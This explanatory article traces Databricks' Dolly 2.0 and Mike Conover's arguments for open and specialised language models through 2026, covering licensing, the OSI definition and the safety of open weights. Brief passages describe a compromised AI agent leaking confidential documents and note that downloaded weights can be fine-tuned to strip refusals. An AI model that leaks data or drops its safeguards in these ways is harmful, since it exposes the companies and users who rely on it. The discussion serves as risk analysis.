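Conover wanted a product that would run any prompt on several models at once and show the answers side by side. It would also save a copy of a model every thousand training steps and send each copy's output to annotators, so developers would have human ratings as well as test scores and their own impressions. He hoped Databricks would build it.

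One of the hosts said all this could be done in a spreadsheet. Conover had tried, and complained that text is awkward to edit in a cell, large files slow down, and he had no good way to lock records or combine ratings from several people. He compared it to emailing photocopies of signed printouts before DocuSign existed.

Switching models can also cause problems, because a prompt written for one may not work on another. Conover had noticed this even between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He wanted the equivalent of regression tests, which programmers run to check that a change hasn't broken anything. A language model could then keep rewriting the prompt until the new model's outputs matched the old one's.

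Conover learned how unreliable prompts could be from a storybook that he and a friend built for his two sons. ChatGPT wrote the story and was supposed to offer three options labelled A, B and C, but about one time in 20 it used a completely different format. If such failures are independent, a story with ten choices has about a 40 percent chance of at least one failure. A person can't check a hundred runs of every prompt, so Conover thought other models would have to do it. Without such automated checks, a company that has built its product around a large commercial model will find it hard to switch to a small one of its own.

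### Conover's view in 2024

When Conover returned to Latent Space in 2024, he said that companies had less and less reason to pretrain their own models. A fairly ordinary model might cost $5 million to $40 million, and its developer would not stay ahead for long. Models from different companies had also begun to behave alike, probably because they were trained on much of the same text.

He expected more from datasets that bring out specific behaviours. Engineers could now afford to add or remove a group of examples, retune the model and see what changed, whereas a year earlier the necessary GPUs had been expensive and hard to get. He thought the judgment people develop this way was a real advantage over competitors. He also recommended private tests, even if that meant having everyone on the team grade 250 outputs.

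Conover's company, Brightwave, used fine-tuning in this limited way. He compared a language model to a stem cell, which can become a kidney cell or an eye cell. Brightwave divided its research assistant's work into steps. Once a step had proved useful and repeatable, the company could have people write examples and tune a model for that step alone. The system took its facts from documents it looked up for each question. Conover still used older machine-learning models where they fitted, partly because developers can know the range of their outputs in advance.

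### Small models in 2026

Databricks at first took the more expensive route. It bought MosaicML in 2023 for a reported $1.3 billion, according to MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models*, and released its own general-purpose model, DBRX, in March 2024. In Latent Space's *Why the Frontier Ecosystem must be Open* (June 2026), Zaharia said the company had changed course because many others were releasing general models and much of the method was simply to use more computing power. Databricks preferred to work on making capable models useful, above all for answering questions about a company's data, with either outside models or tuned components.

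By 2025, Conover's argument had spread well beyond Databricks. That year, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper by Nvidia researchers, applied it to agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. The paper argued that most of those steps are narrow and repetitive, so small models can handle them and developers can use large models only for the rest.

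Zaharia's example was a model Databricks had trained to turn pages of PDF and Word documents into structured data. He said general models such as Anthropic's Fable can almost do this, but they get some details wrong and use a huge number of tokens on each page image. The specialised model does it better for about a hundredth of the cost. This strongly supports Conover's argument, on the kind of high-volume office task he had in mind.

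The training method has changed since Dolly, which learned from ready-made answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Zaharia said this had become easier because base models now make better attempts to learn from. In some of Databricks' work, an open model generates its own practice tasks, trains on them and then beats Opus and GPT-5.5, large models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at a particular job. He didn't give the open model's size, so the result is better evidence for specialised models than for small ones.

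Reynold Xin, another Databricks founder, emphasized general models more in the same interview. He thought they already reasoned well enough that companies could replace much traditional software by putting the right data in one place and adding an agent. Databricks had just launched products built this way for security and marketing teams. This is close to Conover's 2023 worry that prompting a general model would be good enough for most purposes.

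Specialised training also still requires the experience that Thurai thought beginners lacked. For the document reader, Databricks relied on a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and helped found the AI company Adept. Databricks offers reinforcement-learning fine-tuning to a limited group of customers. Some of its customers want only GPUs and software, but others ask for help building the tests and training data. Zaharia expected the work to get much easier, but he didn't know when an ordinary customer would be able to supply some data, describe a task and get a good model.

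## The case for open models and its critics

Databricks gave away Dolly 2.0's parameters, its training code and the training examples employees had written. Conover told Latent Space that this would spare businesses legal worries, let them keep sensitive data in-house and help other developers. It would also let outsiders look for ethical and security problems that an internal team might miss.

### Legal clarity

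Conover said he was not a lawyer and declined to speculate about what other models' terms required, but he argued that people "like to be able to move confidently". LLaMA's licence allowed only research, and OpenAI's terms created uncertainty about anything built on the Alpaca data. Databricks had told businesses plainly that they could build on Dolly 2.0, and Conover thought this explained much of the enthusiasm for it.

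One of the hosts raised the less clear case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets people use and share a model but forbids certain uses. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses as examples. The host said that such licences were unproven and did not yet count as open source. He added that existing open-source licences were mostly about code, while the value had moved to the weights, or model parameters.

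Software licences are poorly suited to model weights because they are essentially copyright licences. Copyright protects what people write, including source code, but an algorithm sets a model's weights. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation says that a file of weights is basically data and contains no copyrightable work. If he is right, a copyright licence gives users a permission they don't need and may leave out rights that matter, such as trade secrets.

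A licence also can't give away rights that the licensor doesn't hold. Dolly 2.0's base model was trained on the Pile, which included Books3, a collection of pirated books. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group, the Rights Alliance, got copies of the Pile removed from the internet. Dolly's MIT licence covers only what Databricks allows, so those books' authors might still have claims. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) raises the same problem for permissively licensed models in general.

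The speakers on the podcast joked about a three-hour rant on the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source licences, and on who gets to decide which licences count as open source. They agreed that a company didn't need the OSI's approval if it told users clearly that commercial use was fine and that it would not sue them.

OSI approval matters more than this suggests. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, told TechTarget that unfamiliar custom licences carry a legal risk that real open-source licences do not. Dolly 2.0 avoided that risk because Databricks chose the MIT licence, which companies' lawyers already knew and the OSI had approved long before. Fontana is also less troubled than Dolan by the mismatch between software licences and model weights, and thinks the more permissive licences are fairly easy to apply to models.

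Even clear licence terms can get lost when developers pass a model on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the cases where an application adopted a model, its developers replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms.

### What counts as open?

The Open Source Initiative published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Its developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

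The definition doesn't always require the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that developers must share the data they legally can and say where to get data that is public or for sale. For private data, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough.

Critics attacked this compromise from both sides. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) called the missing data requirement a gap that someone would eventually have to fill. Meta, whose Llama models did not meet the definition, rejected it immediately, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). The OSI replies that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that training data is not equivalent to source code because developers can modify a trained model without it.

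Dolly is a good example of the OSI's point, since Conover's team changed how GPT-J behaved without touching the Pile. But a developer does need the training data to find out why a model has a certain bias, or to build a version that never saw Books3. Fontana thinks there are still strong arguments for treating training data as the source code of AI.

*OSI AI* (2024), a blog post, objects instead to the OSI's approval requirement. Software under a new licence could always count as open source before the OSI approved it. Under the AI definition, a developer could publish all the data, code and parameters, let people do whatever they liked with them, and still not qualify because its terms lacked approval. The OSI thus claimed an authority that the podcast's speakers had dismissed.

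Dolly 2.0 does well by this standard:

| Part of Dolly 2.0 | What is public | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All three sizes | MIT licence |
| Code | Databricks' code for tuning and EleutherAI's for pretraining | Commercial use allowed |
| Tuning data | All of the roughly 15,000 records | Commercial use allowed, with credit and the same licence for altered versions |
| Pretraining data | A full description of the Pile, but copies are harder to find since the takedowns | Mixed, with some copyrighted books |

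OSI volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, the base model for Dolly 2.0, passed, while Llama 2, Mixtral and Grok did not. The OSI says these results were not certifications, and its list doesn't include Dolly. But Databricks added only published data and code to Pythia, so Dolly 2.0 would probably pass too. That would support Latent Space's description of it as truly open, made 18 months before the definition was written.

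Few current models would do as well. TechTarget cites a May 2026 survey of 68 models by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk. Of the 40 that were not closed, none qualified as open source; 20 had open weights and 20 had tighter restrictions. O'Grady's terms match a four-level scale that the G7 technology ministers published in June to replace the simple division into open and closed.

Licences are less of an obstacle. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found that 61.4 percent of the top 500 models had permissive ones, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. When developers hold something back, it is usually the training data and code. The Linux Foundation has written a licence specifically for models, OpenMDW, which covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets but lets publishers choose what they release. Nvidia has adopted it, but the foundation still submitted it to the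 OSI in August 2026 for the approval that the podcast's speakers thought unnecessary. The OSI's own definition isn't settled either. According to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), the OSI began a series of meetings about the definition's future that autumn.

### Control over sensitive data

In the first Dolly announcement, Conover and colleagues argued that the data that companies would most like to use with AI is often their most sensitive. In the interview, Conover said that for public material such as forum posts, companies should use whatever model works best, including OpenAI's. But he said other data amounted to state secrets, or regulations barred companies from sending it to a third party. He added that some people didn't want to go through procurement for another supplier.

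Conover's next job showed that suppliers can overcome much of this reluctance. At Brightwave, he was the third party asking investment firms for confidential research. He told Latent Space in 2024 that the firms trusted Brightwave partly because his co-founder had run a federally regulated derivatives exchange and because the company had built in access controls from the start.

Running a model in-house doesn't keep data safe by itself, either. In their June 2026 interview with Latent Space, Databricks' founders discussed how an AI agent could read confidential documents, install compromised software and leak what it had read. That could happen with an open model on a company's own servers.

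A supplier can alter or withdraw a model, and Conover had seen that prompts written for one version may fail on the next. A company with its own copy of the weights avoids this risk because it can keep using the same model for years.

### Shared progress

Conover said that within 24 hours of the Dolly 2.0 release, people had translated its dataset into Spanish and Japanese. He also suggested using Google Translate to put each request into Spanish and back, which would give a second wording for the same answer. He compared a good open dataset to a video game upgrade that lets a character jump twice, because any developer can add it to a model to give the model a new ability.

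The hosts asked him about three other open projects of that spring.

OpenAssistant was a chat model and dataset built by volunteers. Conover called it awesome and was eager to use the data for "Dolly three", which Databricks never released. The volunteers ended the project in late 2023 and left a final, larger dataset.

**Cerebras-GPT** was a family of base models with up to 13 billion parameters. Its developer, Cerebras, makes a chip so large that a model doesn't have to be split across several. Conover hadn't looked closely at the technology, but he had used the model and thought it was about as good as EleutherAI's or slightly worse. It suggested to him that having one's own base model was not that important. Cerebras now sells fast access to other developers' models.

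**RedPajama**, a copy of LLaMA's pretraining data led by the start-up Together, came out on the morning of the recording. Conover's team had considered making one and knew how hard it was. Meta's paper describes in a single paragraph how the company filtered Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. One step used a model that predicted whether Wikipedia would cite a page, but anyone copying the method had to train that model and choose the cut-off. Together and its partners later trained their own models and released a dataset of 30 trillion tokens that October.

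Conover predicted that an open copy of LLaMA as good as Meta's would appear within five months, and said he would be disappointed otherwise. About two months later, in June 2023, the Berkeley researchers Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu finished OpenLLaMA, which they had trained on RedPajama in sizes of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They reported scores comparable to LLaMA's on most tests, though the first version handled spaces in a way that made it unsuitable for writing code. They did not copy LLaMA's two largest sizes, and there was little reason to after Meta released Llama 2 in July under terms that allowed most commercial use. Conover was right about the smaller models, and the speed supports his argument, since Geng and Liu did not have to rebuild the data.

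Open models are difficult to fund, and a developer that gives them away usually needs another source of income. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla figures for 2026 in which open models account for 20 percent of use, measured in tokens, but only 4 percent of revenue.

### What Databricks gains

Databricks has a commercial interest in open models. When a host suggested in 2023 that the company had released Dolly partly out of kindness and partly to advertise, Conover played down the advertising and said Databricks wanted to show other teams a sensible approach. But he also said of its open releases, "It's both good business and it's good for the community." Databricks' founders had created Spark and given it away, and people had found uses for it that the company could serve. In 2024 he acknowledged that Databricks gains when more people have data like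 Dolly's.

This doesn't refute his arguments, but it helps explain what Databricks chooses to open. In June 2026, Matei Zaharia gave Latent Space a similar account of Omnigent, a free program for running and sharing AI agents. He said it makes sense to open a layer that improves as more people build on it. Spark could connect to many databases because outsiders wrote the connectors. Omnigent had been out for only a few days, and he guessed that about half of the recent additions came from outside Databricks. The company charges for services that need staff on call, such as keeping a customer's database from losing data overnight.

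Zaharia also said that businesses once locked into Oracle want an open foundation for their data, and Reynold Xin credited open file formats with helping Databricks overtake its rival Snowflake. These are Conover's arguments about control and shared progress, applied to the software and data around a model, which can itself be closed. Omnigent works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose underlying models outsiders cannot inspect.

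### Scrutiny and misuse

Inspection was central to Conover's argument about safety. He adapted a saying from open-source programming that with many eyes, all bugs are shallow. He said nobody yet knew what problems AI systems would cause, and that people who work on ethics, bias and security should be able to study how a system was built instead of having to trust a company that said it had a team working on those issues.

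There is good evidence that outsiders do examine open data. Wang and colleagues measured how training on the Dolly records affected a model's toxicity, and Argilla's users corrected the records. Neither would have been possible if Databricks had kept the data private.

But finding a fault in a model is easier than fixing it. When programmers find a bug in open-source software, they publish a correction and users install it. A bias in a model may be spread over billions of parameters, and correcting it can require retraining the model. The developer also cannot recall copies of the old version that people have already downloaded.

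Databricks knew that Dolly 2.0 had such faults. It warned in the model card that the Pile contains text many users would find objectionable, and that Dolly is likely to reflect it, openly when someone asks for such material and sometimes subtly through biased associations. Dolly was too weak for this to do much damage, but the decision to release a more capable model with the same faults would be harder.

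The interview doesn't discuss people who want to do harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can avoid these controls, and can use cheap fine-tuning like Dolly's to train away the model's refusals. Licences do little to prevent this. The OSI's definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose and leaves safety to regulation. A RAIL licence forbids harmful uses, but a criminal can ignore it.

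The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, credits open-weight models with large benefits for research and business, especially for people with fewer resources. It also warns that developers can't recall these models, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

Some of that misuse has now happened. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models, so keeping weights private would not have stopped all of the attacks. The centre also said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new, and that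 good security practice would prevent nearly all it had seen. This is evidence against Conover's optimism, but it doesn't show that open release does more harm than good.

### Other remarks on risk

Conover's greatest hope for AI was that it might settle disputes between states. Meta had built CICERO, a system that plays the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and then move simultaneously. He imagined that where human mediators had failed, governments could use such systems to find agreements that no side could exploit. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and an agreed way to win. Governments often disagree about both, and each would have to trust a system that a rival might have designed. Open models could make that trust easier, since both sides could examine the same model, though Conover didn't make that connection.

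Near the end, one of the hosts recalled forgetting the rain cover for his tent on his first camping trip to Yellowstone. It rained, and he learned from the mistake. A model faces no such consequences when it gives bad advice. Conover replied that models can at least detect some of their own errors. A model writing an answer has only the text so far to work from, but it can review a finished answer as a whole, which is easier. He suggested asking a model to criticise its own plan for a trip. That may catch careless mistakes, but a model with no information about rain covers will overlook the omission again.

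Conover wasn't sure how much models could improve by criticizing their own output. The gains might soon stop, or models might keep improving by learning from themselves, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had by playing against itself. He called the second possibility "a much more interesting scenario" and didn't ask how people would keep control of such models.

He was more wary of AI that imitates people. A song with AI-generated versions of Drake and the Weeknd had just come out, and he expected convincing avatars of ordinary people, built from what they had written at work or online. He doubted that society knew how to adapt.

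### Open models in late 2026

Dolly was far behind ChatGPT, but the gap between open and closed models is now much smaller. A Hugging Face report from autumn 2026, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, puts open models two to five months behind the best closed ones, at about a tenth of the cost. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

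A short gap between open and closed models strengthens Conover's case to businesses, because they can now own a model nearly as good as the one they would otherwise rent. It also makes the safety problem more urgent. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can restrict access, but people may be able to download an open model with the same ability a few months later, leaving defenders only those months to prepare.

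In August, the Open Source Initiative told members in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026) that the US government was considering trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at open-weight and open-source AI. Such measures could discourage new releases or keep American companies from using foreign models, but they can't take back weights people already have.
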